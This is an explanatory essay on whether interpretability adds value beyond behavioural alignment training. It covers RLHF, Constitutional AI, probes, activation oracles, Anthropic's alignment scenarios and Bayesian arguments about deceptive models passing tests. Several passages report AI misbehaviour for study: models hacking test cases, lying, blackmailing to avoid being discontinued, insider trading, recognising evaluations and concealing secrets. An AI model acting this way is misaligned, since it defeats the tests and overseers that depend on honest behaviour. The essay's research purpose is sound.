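# Whether interpretability adds value when behavioural alignment training already works

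## Behavioural training, interpretability and the claim that interpretability helps in every scenario

Interpretability is the part of AI research that reads or alters a model's internal states to explain, predict or check its behaviour. Behavioural alignment training, the standard approach to making a language model safe and useful, rewards good outputs or has the model imitate them, without using its internal states. Developers then judge the model by its outputs.

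Researchers who favour interpretability often argue that it helps however hard alignment (getting AI systems to act as people intend) turns out to be. *Core views on AI safety* (2023), which explains the research strategy of Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, contains much of the reasoning. The claim is easy to believe if alignment is hard, since few people would then want to rely on good behaviour alone. It is less obvious if training on behaviour produces aligned models and behavioural tests show this, because examining the models' internals may then add little beyond debugging and reassurance.

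### Training a model through its outputs

A language model is first trained on a very large body of text to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). This training alone does not make it answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) illustrates this with the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, which had only this initial training, named George W. Bush and then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and the calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which had further training, gave Bush's name and his dates in office and stopped.

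Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is one of the methods behind that change. Developers typically start by fine-tuning the model on well-written questions and answers so that it learns the format. They then ask people to compare pairs of answers and use these comparisons to train a reward model, usually a copy of the same language model modified to give any answer a single score. Finally, the language model produces many answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model's parameters to make the tokens in high-scoring answers more likely.

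Suppose a user writes that they have a presentation tomorrow and are panicking. One answer tells them to stop overthinking it. Another grants that this is stressful and suggests a single practice run and some rest. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers, the standard reward model treats the probability that a person prefers A as

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

Two answers with equal scores each have a one-half probability of being preferred, and a lead of two points raises the higher-scoring answer's probability to about 88%. Training sets the scores so that these probabilities fit the choices people made. If people keep choosing the warmer answer, warm answers score higher, and the language model drifts towards them even on prompts nobody has labelled. Lambert calls the score at best a proxy for what people want, and developers have to limit the optimisation because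 a model pushed too far towards a high score can get worse by any other measure.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes OpenAI's InstructGPT, the case that made the recipe standard. The InstructGPT models have the same architecture as GPT-3 and differ from it only through fine-tuning on human data. Such training changes a great deal inside the network, but it is behavioural because the signal that decides the direction of the change comes from the text alone.

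Human labels are slow and expensive to collect. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) replaced human judgements of harm with a "constitution" of roughly ten principles written in ordinary language. In one example, they asked a model trained only to be helpful how to break into a neighbour's wifi, and it recommended an app that does not exist. The researchers then had the model criticise its answer, which it described as an invasion of privacy and possibly illegal. When asked to rewrite the answer, it advised against the idea and mentioned the legal trouble. They repeated this process several times, drawing a principle at random for each round, and then fine-tuned a fresh pretrained model on the final rewrites.

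In the reinforcement learning stage that follows, the fine-tuned model gives two answers to each harmful prompt, and a feedback model picks the one that better fits a principle. The researchers trained a reward model on these choices and on human labels for helpfulness, then continued as in RLHF. Constitutional AI therefore uses a model instead of people to judge harmlessness, but it still trains on judgements of the output.

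Both methods are now part of a larger set of techniques that developers call post-training. Lambert groups RLHF with instruction tuning and a newer kind of reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics problems. This newer kind also normally rewards the model's output.

### Testing a model by its outputs

A behavioural evaluation assesses a model only by its outputs, including any reasoning it writes before its answer. In a very small one, a researcher would give a model the wifi request a hundred times in different wordings and count the refusals.

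Bai and colleagues ran a larger evaluation, which had to measure both helpfulness and harmlessness because a model that answers every question with "I don't know" is harmless but useless. Crowdworkers held open-ended conversations and chose between replies from different models. The researchers used these choices to calculate separate Elo scores, the kind used to rate chess players, for helpfulness and harmlessness. At a given level of helpfulness, the models trained on AI feedback were rated less harmful than those trained on human feedback.

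Crowdworkers were told to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless replies. Bai and colleagues say this is why the model trained only for helpfulness and the one trained for both helpfulness and harmlessness did not differ more on harmlessness. A behavioural score always depends on the prompts used and the rule for judging replies. Most measurements have a similar limitation, and it is not a serious one, but it means that a good score on one set of prompts is only indirect evidence about others.

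### The white-box tools

Black-box methods use only a model's inputs and outputs, while white-box methods also use its weights or activations. The weights are numbers set during training that stay the same for every prompt, and the activations are numbers the network computes as it processes a particular text. For each token, every layer adds its contribution to a running total, a list of several thousand numbers called the residual stream. After a model reads a favourable film review, the list at the last token will usually carry the information that the review was favourable, though there may be no single number that represents this. The tools below extract such information or insert it.

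A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's activations to detect one property. To build one for favourable reviews, a researcher runs many labelled reviews through the model, saves the activation h from each, and fits a vector w and a constant b so that w·h + b is high for favourable reviews and low for unfavourable ones. Running the probe takes very little compute. Training it requires labelled examples, so it finds only what somebody thought to look for. A successful probe shows that the information is present in the activations, but not that the model uses it.

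A sparse autoencoder is a second network, trained without labels, that splits each activation into many components, with only a few active at once, and then rebuilds the activation from those few. Training penalises both inaccurate rebuilding and having too many active components. Researchers hope that each component then has a readable meaning, which they try to work out from the texts on which it is most active. A component might respond to legal language or to signs that the user is a woman. The names researchers give components are guesses, and a component may not match any concept a person would recognise.

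In steering, a researcher adds a vector to a model's activations, or removes one, to change the model's behaviour. A common way to find the vector is to average the activations over cheerful texts and subtract the average over gloomy ones. If adding this vector makes the model's replies more cheerful, the researcher has learned that this direction in the activations affects what the model writes, which a probe cannot show.

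All of these leave a person with numbers to interpret. Activation oracles are meant to give answers in words instead. They are language models trained to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained theirs on about a million examples of three kinds: questions about the hidden instructions a model had received, yes-or-no questions about a text (such as whether its sentiment is positive), and predictions of the tokens before or after those whose activations the oracle was given. Training took only ten hours on one high-end graphics processor for a model of eight billion parameters.

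To use the oracle, a researcher writes a question preceded by some placeholder tokens and, early in the oracle's own processing, adds one activation from the other model at each placeholder. This is steering put to a new use. If h is the oracle's activation at a placeholder and v is the activation to be examined, the new value is

h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖,

where ‖·‖ is the length of a vector. The formula rescales v to the length of h, so that activations from different layers arrive at a comparable strength.

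Karvonen and colleagues tried this on models that conceal information. One group had been fine-tuned to play the game Taboo, giving hints about a secret word such as "tree" without using it. The researchers collected activations from a conversation in which the word did not occur and asked the oracle about them. It named the right word in 21% of cases, against 4% for the best earlier white-box method. On models that follow coded instructions and conceal them, the oracle scored 59% and the best earlier white-box method 52%. A third group adapted its answers to the user's gender but denied knowing it. The oracle also beat the earlier white-box methods on this group, where the best of them used sparse autoencoders.

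The comparison with black-box methods was closer. In the best of those, the researchers wrote the opening of a user's message, such as "The secret is", and let the model complete it. The oracles matched or beat this method on two of the three secret-keeping tasks, but it did better on the third without using the model's activations.

*Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere et al., 2026), later work by an overlapping team, is less favourable about the tool. It reports that the oracles state falsehoods and give answers too vague to be wrong. An oracle may also reconstruct the surrounding text from the activations and answer from that text, a problem the team calls text inversion. A black-box reader could do the same with the original text, so success of this kind is no evidence of insight into the model. With better training data and activations from several layers, the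 team raised the score on its own benchmark from 0.244 to 0.435, where zero is chance, but still described the gain in capability as marginal. When the team trained oracles further on a set of narrow tasks, they consistently failed to beat simple linear probes.

Some of the faults are easy to remedy. On the Taboo task, the original oracle answered correctly 46.6% of the time when given the activations of a single token. Bauer and colleagues then drew ten answers per case and kept only the cases in which at least eight agreed. In the 19.4% of cases that remained, 94.3% of the answers were correct. They also expect improvement from natural language autoencoders, a newer method that takes its training descriptions from the activations themselves instead of from another model's questions and answers. But they concede that in many settings, though not all, reading the model's written reasoning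 can give the same insight, which matters more than the benchmark score for judging what interpretability adds to behavioural methods.

### Three scenarios and two goals

In *Core views on AI safety*, Anthropic starts from the position that it doesn't know how hard it will be to build advanced AI that is broadly safe. It could be anything from very easy to impossible, and Anthropic divides this range into three scenarios.

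In the optimistic scenario, existing techniques such as RLHF and Constitutional AI are largely sufficient for alignment, and a safety failure is very unlikely to cause a catastrophe. The main risks are then misuse, toxic output, and the effects of automation and shifts in power between states. In the intermediate scenario, catastrophe is possible or even plausible, but a large scientific and engineering effort can prevent it. In the pessimistic scenario, nobody can reliably control a system much more capable than people, so nobody should build one. Anthropic gave no official probabilities for the three scenarios. In a forum discussion of the document, Chris Olah wrote that opinions within the company averaged out to a roughly even spread, with no real empirical evidence so far to shift it.

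The document sets two goals for all three scenarios: better techniques for making AI systems safer, and better ways of identifying how safe or unsafe they are. In the optimistic scenario, where alignment is easy, the techniques help developers train beneficial systems, and safety assessments demonstrate that the systems are safe. In the intermediate scenario, where alignment is moderately hard, the techniques may avert catastrophe, and the assessments are essential for making sure that the remaining risk is low. In the pessimistic scenario, where alignment is impossible, the techniques' failure serves as a warning, and the assessments make it possible to convince the rest of the world that it should stop.

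Interpretability is meant to serve the goal of identifying how safe AI systems are. Anthropic was interested in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer a neural network into algorithms that people can understand. It hoped this would allow something like a code review, in which auditors would either find the unsafe parts of a model or give strong guarantees that there were none. The document calls this a "big, risky bet". The general claim is that measuring safety is useful in every scenario and interpretability measures safety, so interpretability is useful in every scenario.

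The conclusion is weaker than it looks, because interpretability is only one way to measure safety. Anthropic lists it under "alignment science" with red-teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour) and the use of language models to evaluate other language models, which are both behavioural methods. In the optimistic scenario, those two methods might be enough to demonstrate safety. The document shows that someone should measure safety in every scenario, but not that they need to look inside the model to do it.

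### Where Anthropic expected interpretability to matter

Anthropic's account of its priorities supports this narrower reading. The company wrote that it wanted its research to be beneficial in optimistic scenarios too, "where the need for technical AI safety research is not as great", and that in that case it might shift effort to helping policymakers. It expected its work on training methods to matter most if safety proved tractable, and expected to rely more on alignment science, including interpretability, the harder the problem proved. It divided even the intermediate scenario into a medium-easy region, where developers can make progress by iterating on techniques like Constitutional AI, and a medium-hard one, where mechanistic interpretability seems the most promising approach.

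Olah's forum reply is plainer still. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, names Olah as one of the first to attempt a systematic programme of understanding how models work internally. Olah wrote that the company's mechanistic interpretability work was "deliberately targeted" at filling gaps in its portfolio for pessimistic scenarios. He described it as a high-risk, high-reward bet that might well not succeed in time. If it did, it would be used to determine whether the world was in a pessimistic scenario and to provide compelling evidence of it.

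Olah added that Anthropic's research as a whole was then in some ways more invested in optimistic scenarios, but his reasons were not about interpretability. He thought there was much to gain from raising the chance of success in moderately difficult scenarios, and much to learn from trying the obvious methods first. The only link he drew to interpretability was that behavioural training helps it. In many pessimistic scenarios, he argued, the easy techniques appear to work and then fail, so researchers need sophisticated models trained with RLHF to study. He did not claim that interpretability improves behavioural training that already works.

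*Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, an essay adapted from a document for an internal Anthropic audience, makes the same division. It describes most current language models as pretty well aligned, and says that if alignment only requires removing behavioural faults that are easy to detect, the problem is at the easy end of the scale and developers are well able to solve it. It lists interpretability among the things that the hard parts of alignment require. It argues that behavioural oversight is likely to get harder as models become more capable, because a more capable model is better at acting aligned in a test, while there is no similar fundamental reason for oversight of a model's internals to get harder with scale.

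Anthropic could consistently invest in research that helps mostly in the pessimistic scenario, because it did not know which scenario it was in and good test results fit both the best and the worst. But the general claim is that interpretability is useful in the optimistic scenario too. The only benefit the document gives for that scenario is demonstrating that systems are safe, which behavioural evaluations also offer. The question is therefore how much interpretability would improve on the best behavioural method available with the same resources, if RLHF, Constitutional AI and their successors are already largely sufficient.

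## The objection, premise by premise

The case against interpretability in the optimistic scenario has four premises:

1. Behavioural alignment training produces models that behave well in use.
2. Behavioural evaluation can show that they do.
3. A further check is worth something only if it changes an outcome or a decision.
4. Black-box methods do whatever work remains as well as interpretability does, or more cheaply.

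If all four premises hold, interpretability adds little beyond debugging (working out the cause of a fault that a behavioural test has already found) and reassurance (making people more comfortable with a model they were going to use anyway).

Premises 1 and 2 are distinct, though easy to confuse, because a developer could have a well-behaved model without good evidence that it is well-behaved. Under premise 3, an interesting discovery about a model doesn't count as a benefit if everyone then does what they would have done without it. Premise 4 is a comparison, so it can be true even if interpretability works well.

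Critics of the objection dispute different premises. Some question premise 1 by asking what "behave well in use" covers, and whether it includes situations nobody has tried. Those who say white-box tools catch rare failures that behavioural tests miss deny premise 2. Those who say such tools make audits more accurate or cheaper, or help developers repair faults, deny premise 4. Those who argue from justified trust mainly dispute premise 3, because they think good evidence for relying on a model is worth having even if the model would have turned out fine.

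Few people defend the whole argument. The researchers who offer the best support for one premise often reject another, or use interpretability themselves.

### Evidence that current models behave well

Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who had worked at the safety organisations FAR.AI and Redwood Research, quit his job in December 2025. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* reports that he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work because he thinks current strategies will be enough. Garriga-Alonso (2025) explains why in *Alignment will happen by default. What’s next?*, though he warns that he is not fully convinced. He observes that models keep getting better at following developers' intentions as developers apply more reinforcement learning, whereas the older theory of AI risk predicted that heavy optimisation would give models goals that people do not share.

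Part of Garriga-Alonso's evidence is an experiment by Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. A model acting as a stock trader, under pressure from colleagues to perform, received a tip about a coming merger and illegally bought the shares. Garriga-Alonso thinks the model was guessing what its managers wanted. He points out that the rate of such behaviour fell to nearly 0% when the researchers added instructions strongly discouraging it, and rose to nearly 100% when they added instructions strongly encouraging it. This is good evidence that the model follows clear instructions, but it gives less reassurance about situations where nobody has thought to give any.

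Some of Garriga-Alonso's evidence depends on interpretability, and he does not argue against it. He cites work in which Cundy and Gleave trained probes to detect lies, based a reward model on them and trained a language model against that reward. The rate of lying fell from 25% to 5%. He was surprised that the probe kept working, since nobody updated it to stop the model from learning to fool it. The reward depended on reading activations, so this was not behavioural alignment training. In a reply to *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, he also listed probes among the obstacles that would keep a model from drifting into pretended alignment, and he called interpretability one of the more tractable and useful research directions. He gives reasons to think that today's techniques suffice, but he includes white-box techniques among them.

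Jan Leike (2026), who leads the Alignment Science team at Anthropic, supports premise 1 more directly. In *Alignment is not solved*, he recalls that the first models trained with a lot of reinforcement learning made him nervous in early 2025. Claude Sonnet 3.7 often cheated on programming tasks by hacking the test cases, OpenAI's o3 lied a lot, and most of these models were willing to blackmail people to avoid being discontinued. He wrote an internal memo about the danger, which he says did not age well. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September, was much better aligned than the models Anthropic had released in May, and Opus 4.5, released in November, was better still.

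Leike measures alignment with automated auditing. Researchers give an auditing model a scenario, such as a shopping assistant for the dark web, and it tries to get the target model to misbehave. A separate model then judges the transcript. This is a behavioural evaluation, and Leike calls it very imperfect but the best measure of alignment available. The remedies were simple. To stop models working as agents from turning on people, a colleague made some examples for supervised training, some prompts for reinforcement learning and some synthetic data for reward modelling. From Sonnet 4.5 onwards, the measured rate of this behaviour was essentially zero.

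This is strong evidence for the objection, but part of it came from inside the models. Good scores mean less if a model shows evaluation awareness, meaning it recognises that it is being tested, whether or not it says so. Anthropic used white-box methods to estimate how much this affected the results. It also found and removed a dataset that had caused much of the awareness in Opus 4.5, and the final model was less aware and less misaligned. Leike's best guess is that awareness had some effect, but a minor one compared with the progress made, though he says he cannot speak for other companies' models. A behavioural method might have supported the same conclusion, but Anthropic's confidence in its behavioural tests rested partly on a white-box check.

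This evidence also falls short of premise 1 because the optimistic scenario concerns advanced AI. Leike describes current work as alignment "on easy mode", since researchers can still read and understand what the models produce. He thinks many current methods will not work in the same way once researchers can't do this. He argues that developers only need a model that is as good as people at alignment research and that they can trust to do it, rather than needing to align a superintelligence directly. He thinks people could still check that model's work.

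Other researchers have become more hopeful but not confident. According to Transformer, in January 2026 David Dalrymple of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency cut his estimate of the probability that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even if alignment research makes no further progress. Even 5% is too high for the optimistic scenario.

### When success leaves nothing to add

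The simplest form of the objection comes from Olah's picture of alignment difficulty, in which safety research raises the probability that things go well by dealing with harder and harder scenarios. *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty* turns this picture into a scale that matches each level of difficulty to the technique that would be enough. At level 1, models turn out aligned by default. RLHF is enough at level 2 and Constitutional AI at level 3. Levels 4 and 5 need scalable oversight, meaning methods that help people supervise work they could not judge unaided. Oversight does not have to use advanced interpretability until level 6, where a deceptive model could pass even a perfect behavioural assessment. The remaining levels range from scenarios that require dangerous experiments to ones where alignment is impossible.

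Let p₁, p₂ and so on be the probabilities of the levels. If developers can apply every technique up to level k, the probability of success is p₁ + p₂ + … + pₖ. Adding interpretability to the techniques up to level 5 therefore raises the probability of success by p₆. Someone who gives level 6 a probability of 10% should think this well worth doing. But in the optimistic scenario p₁, p₂ and p₃ add up to nearly 1, so p₆ is close to zero and interpretability adds almost nothing.

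Olah drew a different lesson from the picture because he was advising people who do not know which level they face. He concluded that they should support any method that reduces the risk in some scenarios and would otherwise go unexplored.

The sum also treats success as all or nothing. Even at level 2, *Ten Levels* allows for systems that pursue a crude substitute for what people want, such as higher reported life satisfaction or a rising share price. A model can be aligned well enough to avoid catastrophe and still have faults that hurt its users. Whether interpretability is worth using on those faults depends on premises 3 and 4.

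### Reaching the same goals without interpretability

Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who later co-founded the French Center for AI Safety, published the best-known defence of something like premise 4 in 2023. He went through the researcher Neel Nanda's list of twenty ways interpretability might reduce the risks of AI and rejected most of them. His most general objection was that other methods can probably achieve almost any goal of interpretability better.

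One of Segerie's examples concerns induction heads, parts of a network that help it continue a pattern from earlier in the text. They appear quite suddenly during training, and Nanda had cited this as a sign that interpretability could help researchers foresee jumps in ability. Segerie replied that behavioural measurements had revealed the jump. Researchers tracked the model's prediction error and tested whether it could copy random sequences of tokens, which it learned to do during training. Examining the model's internals showed only that the heads appeared at the same time.

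He argued similarly that people who audited models for misalignment did so by talking to them and judging the answers, and that interpretability had played no part in finding the prompts that get round GPT models' safety training. If a laboratory announced that it had discovered deception in a model, he would expect the discovery to have come mostly from ordinary prompting. He also doubted that a list of a model's internal components would reveal danger, since a component that responds to pictures of guns may belong to a dangerous system or to one that is good at recognising guns.

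Segerie did not accept the rest of the objection. He thought nobody was ready to align powerful AI and wanted to slow its development, perhaps for decades. He preferred reading a model's written reasoning to examining its activations partly because he wanted developers to build systems whose reasoning stays readable. So a person can accept premise 4 without being optimistic about alignment.

More than a year later he graded his own claims and withdrew some of them. He thought he had probably been wrong to call interpretability research harmful, and that he had been a little too strong in calling its use to audit deception "out of reach". Sparse autoencoders had worked better than he expected. He was also impressed by simple probes that caught models trained to misbehave on a trigger, and he admitted he had undervalued scientific understanding. He marked his general complaint as uncertain,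 between 30% and 70%, but still thought it basically right because he could not name a mechanistic interpretability technique that beat conventional ones at a practical goal on a realistic task.

Some of the strongest support for premise 4 comes from people who work on interpretability. In the fireside chat *White-box Methods for AI Control*, Nanda agreed that sparse autoencoders do not seem to work especially well compared with simple baselines. He recommended picking a practical problem and trying the simplest methods first, starting with prompting, which had solved the last two problems his team tried. He still expects interpretability to improve safeguards as one method among several.

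In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025), Christopher Potts, who works on interpretability at Stanford, reaches a similar verdict on safety. He thinks interpretability has already improved models in other ways. For instance, the discovery of induction heads led to better designs for a rival type of network. But he attributes the gains in safety mostly to behavioural evaluations, trial-and-error changes to training and sound software design. His main example is the version of GPT-4o that flattered users to an extreme degree. People noticed the problem in the model's behaviour, traced its causes through informal analysis, and fixed it by changing the post-training and the system prompt (the standing instructions a developer gives a model). As far as the public knows, no analysis of the model's internals helped anyone foresee the problem or fix it.

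Potts also says that if his livelihood depended on judging a model's risk, he would rely on a huge amount of adversarial behavioural testing in the near term. He would invest in interpretability for the long term, because he expects behavioural tests to start failing as the stakes rise and people attack the systems harder. This is close to accepting premise 4 for today's models and rejecting it for later ones.

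Premise 4 can be confused with the weaker claim that interpretability is "neither sufficient nor necessary for alignment". That claim is a heading in *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025), by the computer scientist Boaz Barak, who warns that he has stated his points without hedges. Even if it is true as stated, it does not establish premise 4, because a tool can be unnecessary and still improve on the alternatives.

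Segerie's critics mostly answered with arguments about the long run. Richard Ngo called Segerie's reasoning the wrong kind for new science, because nobody could have listed the uses of electricity before knowing what it was. Segerie replied that this proves too much, and he has a point, because the same defence would cover almost any basic research, including research into better behavioural tests. Ngo himself thought too many junior researchers were choosing interpretability. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind defended interpretability as a way to create new abilities that later alignment techniques could build on. For example, AI systems in a debate could criticise each other's internal reasoning, though he was unsure how much this would add to ordinary cross-examination.

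Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research thought that trying to understand a model from its smallest parts upwards would be useful only if it achieved very ambitious goals. An explanation of a model with a trillion parameters would run to about 100 million words, or 200,000 pages, even if it were a thousand times shorter than the model. He saw more clearly how high-level methods that do not need a complete explanation could be useful.

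Dmitry Vaintrob later replied to general arguments against interpretability as a class. A critic who says that interpretability will hardly ever make AI noticeably safer is making a claim about the great majority of possible futures. Vaintrob argued that one plausible assumption about the future under which the criticism fails is enough to refute it. He offered such an assumption for each of three criticisms.

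One criticism is that a network could hide deception so well that no inspection would find it. Vaintrob accepts that such networks can exist, but he notes that developers get their models through training, which can learn only a special class of networks where deception need not be so well hidden. Another criticism is that models are too complicated to understand neuron by neuron. He agrees, but compares the task to judging whether a bridge will stand, which engineers can do without tracking the vibrations of its crystals. If deception is similarly a large-scale feature, checking for it might involve only a few active processes per token and take very little compute. The last criticism is that dangerous AI will arrive before the tools are ready. He considers this the most serious, but thinks the field is closer to having those tools than it looks.

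Vaintrob does not claim that any of these hopeful stories is more than 50% likely, or that interpretability deserves more effort than black-box testing. His reply works against anyone who calls interpretability hopeless. It is much weaker against premise 4, which is only the claim that something else does the job as well or with fewer resources. His examples also concern deceptive models that behavioural tests might miss, so they assume that premise 1 or premise 2 is false. His reply does show that nobody can establish premise 4 by general argument. Premise 4 is an empirical claim, and testing it requires experiments that compare white-box and black-box methods on the same task.

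### What a further check is worth

The consequences of premise 3, which sounds like common sense, depend heavily on how likely a hidden flaw is. Suppose that a model has passed its behavioural tests. Deploying it causes a loss of 100 if it has a serious flaw and no loss if it is sound. Holding it back causes a loss of 5 in either case. Suppose also that a white-box tool is free to run and raises an alarm for 60% of flawed models and 5% of sound ones.

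If 2% of the models that pass the tests are flawed, deploying them all has an expected loss of 2.0 per model. If the developer instead holds back every model the tool flags, the expected loss is lower. Out of 1,000 models, 20 are flawed, and the tool flags 12 of them along with 49 of the 980 sound ones. The loss is 305 from holding back these 61 models and 800 from deploying the 8 flawed models the tool misses. The total is 1,105, or about 1.1 per model, so the tool removes almost half of the expected loss.

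If only 0.05% of models are flawed, the same tool is useless. Out of 100,000 models, 50 are flawed. The tool flags 30 of them and about 5,000 sound ones, so only 0.6% of flagged models are flawed. Deploying a flagged model then has an expected loss of about 0.6, while holding it back has a loss of 5. The developer should deploy it despite the flag, so running the tool changes nothing. Holding back every flagged model would raise the expected loss per model from 0.05 to about 0.27.

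The threshold lies where the loss avoided equals the cost of holding back the flagged models. If p is the share of flawed models,

100 × 0.6p = 5 × (0.6p + 0.05(1 − p)),

which gives p ≈ 0.44%. There is an upper limit as well. Above 5%, a developer without the tool should hold every model back, and above about 11% even a model that sets off no alarm is too risky to deploy.

| Share of flawed models | Chance that an alarm is right | Best expected loss without the tool | Best expected loss with the tool |
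|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 0.6% | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0.44% | 5% | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| 2% | 20% | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| 5% | 39% | 5.0 | 2.4 |
| 15% | 68% | 5.0 | 5.0 |

These figures are invented, and changing them moves the threshold. If the tool wrongly flagged 0.5% of sound models instead of 5%, the threshold would fall to about 0.04%. If a flawed model cost 10,000 instead of 100, the threshold would fall to about 0.004%. The objection therefore holds only if failures are limited in cost as well as rare.

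The comparison so far is with doing nothing more, which overstates the tool's value. Suppose the developer could instead run another round of behavioural tests at the same cost, and this would catch half of the flawed models with the same rate of false alarms. If 2% of models are flawed, the extra tests would reduce the expected loss to about 1.3. The added value of interpretability would then be the difference between 1.3 and 1.1, not the whole drop from 2.0. Premise 4 can therefore weaken the case for interpretability even when premise 2 is false.

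Shah once doubted that audits make a difference, and his argument also applies to the example. If an audit finds that a model is fine, he wrote, the model would have been fine without the audit. If the audit finds that the model is deadly, the developer holds it back and somebody else causes the disaster instead. The second case challenges the assumption that holding a model back avoids the loss. This challenge matters most when several developers are close to building equally dangerous systems, and much less for an ordinary fault in one company's product.

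The first half is true in hindsight, but developers have to decide whether to use the tool before they know whether their model is sound. Suppose two developers both have sound models, but the first has evidence that justifies putting the chance of a flaw at 0.05%, and the second has only enough to justify 2%. The tool is worth nothing to the first and about 0.9 per model to the second, although all it could do to either model is raise a false alarm. The objection therefore requires both that training has produced a sound model and that the developer is justified in being very confident that it has.

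A good record with earlier models would not be enough to justify that confidence. Even if every earlier model that passed the same tests had turned out to be sound, a developer would need about 685 of them to be 95% confident that the share of flawed ones was below 0.44%. No developer has released close to that many frontier models, and a new model may differ from the old ones in ways that matter. Most of the confidence would have to come from knowing how far good behaviour in training and testing carries over to the situations where people will use the model.

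## What it means for behavioural training to work

People who say that behavioural training works may be making any of three claims about a model. The weakest claim, test success, is that the model passes its developer's tests. A stronger claim, good conduct in use, is that it behaves well across the situations in which people use it. The strongest claim, sound aims, is that training has taught it aims that would also lead it to behave well in situations nobody has met yet.

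Suppose a company trains an assistant to check its accounts. The assistant achieves test success if it reports every planted error in a thousand sample ledgers, and good conduct in use if it then reports the real errors too. But it may have learned to aim to please whoever reads the accounts. As long as the readers want to hear about errors, it will behave exactly like an assistant that aims for accurate accounts. The two will differ only when a manager would prefer not to hear about an error. If that never happens, the assistant could behave well for as long as it is used without having sound aims.

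Tests can also leave out part of ordinary use. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* (2025) acknowledges that the alignment evaluations included no images and no conversations in languages other than English.

Developers can find out whether a model passes its tests by running them, though they may misjudge some answers. Before release, they can only predict how the model will behave in use, and afterwards they learn about its behaviour only as far as they monitor it. A model may have sound aims, but developers can still only infer this after years of use, because some of the situations that would settle the question have not happened.

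The objection to interpretability is strongest if we assume that a model has sound aims and that its developer knows this. The optimistic scenario assumes only that existing techniques are largely sufficient, not that anyone can tell whether they are. Developers in that scenario must still infer the model's aims from test results, so the objection is only as strong as that inference.

### Two scenarios with the same test results

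Anthropic described the weak point of this inference in *Core views on AI safety*. If its research on supervision and training went well, it expected to produce models that appear aligned even on very hard tests, including honeypots, which tempt a model to misbehave by giving it an apparently safe opportunity. Such results could mean that the world is in a very optimistic scenario, where the models have sound aims, or in one of the most pessimistic, where they recognise the tests and play along. Anthropic thought telling these cases apart "seems nearly impossible with other approaches, but merely very difficult with interpretability".

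Bayes' theorem makes the argument precise. Let S be the hypothesis that a model has sound aims and D the hypothesis that it is deceptive, meaning that it behaves well in tests in order to pass them. After the model passes,

P(S | pass) / P(D | pass) = [P(S) / P(D)] × [P(pass | S) / P(pass | D)].

The last factor, the likelihood ratio, measures how strongly the result favours sound aims. If a deceptive model is as likely to pass as a sound one, the ratio is 1 and the odds don't change, however hard the tests are.

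Passing is still informative because a model can be flawed without being deceptive. Suppose a developer starts with the probabilities in the table, and a model with plain flaws, which it doesn't hide, has a 1% chance of passing.

| Hypothesis | Probability before the tests | Chance of passing | Probability after passing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound aims | 70% | 100% | 98.2% |
| Plain flaws | 29% | 1% | 0.4% |
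| Deception | 1% | 100% | 1.4% |

The developer has learned a great deal, since the probability of sound aims has risen from 70% to 98%. But the odds of sound aims against deception are still 70 to 1, and deception now accounts for more than three-quarters of the remaining doubt, up from a thirtieth. Good behavioural tests therefore leave mostly doubt that more tests of the same sort cannot reduce.

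A white-box tool could help here even if it were no better than the one in the earlier decision example, which flagged 60% of flawed models and 5% of sound ones. If it doesn't flag the model, the odds that the model's aims are sound rise from 70 to 1 to about 166 to 1. If it does, they fall to about 6 to 1, so the model is still probably sound but should be examined more closely. The 60% detection rate is hard to establish. Researchers can measure it on model organisms, which they train to have a known flaw, but a model that became deceptive in some other way might have different internals.

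The assumption that a deceptive model always passes is also a strong one. Suppose such a model mistakes 1% of tests for real use and misbehaves each time. Its chance of passing 500 tests in a row is only 0.7%, so passing them all would be strong evidence against deception. But if it misbehaves in only one in a hundred of those cases, its chance of passing them all rises to 95%, and doing so is almost no evidence against deception. The argument from *Core views* therefore depends on deceptive models being good at recognising tests and rarely misbehaving even when they mistake a test for real use.

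### What the formal version proves

*On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) turns the argument into a theorem. A test E can produce only a finite subset H_E of the set H of all possible conversations. An alignment hypothesis θ determines a policy π_θ(a | h, z), the probability that the model takes action a after conversation h when it observes a signal z. The signal can be anything that correlates with being tested, such as a stock phrase in the instructions.

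The theorem has three assumptions:

- The tester observes only conversations in H_E.
- The model's behaviour can depend on z.
- There are two different hypotheses, θ and θ′, whose policies agree on H_E and differ outside it.

So no test limited to H_E can determine whether θ or θ′ is true, which statisticians call a failure of identifiability. The probability of any test conversation depends on how the tester chooses prompts and how the model replies, averaged over the values of z. The tester's part is the same under both hypotheses, and so is the model's, by the third assumption. Every possible set of results therefore has the same probability under θ and θ′, and so does any score calculated from the results.

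The third assumption already contains most of the conclusion, and something similar is true of any finite set of tests. Engineers load a bridge only so many times, but they trust it afterwards because physics makes it very unlikely that a bridge would pass every test and then collapse in normal traffic. Santos-Grueiro presents the theorem as a conditional result, not a universal impossibility, and does not claim that good behaviour implies deception or that behavioural tests are useless. In Bayesian terms, he shows that some pairs of hypotheses have a likelihood ratio of 1, but not how probable the bad hypothesis in such a pair is.

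A simulation in the same work shows how large the hidden difference can be. An agent has to cross a bridge over lava, and in the tests the bridge always has blue guardrails. One version avoids the lava whatever it observes, while another avoids it only when there are plenty of guardrails and otherwise takes a short cut. Over 100,000 test runs each, the first version failed 0.009% of the time and the second 0.008%. When Santos-Grueiro made the guardrails appear only half the time, the first failed 0.024% of the time and the second 48.4%.

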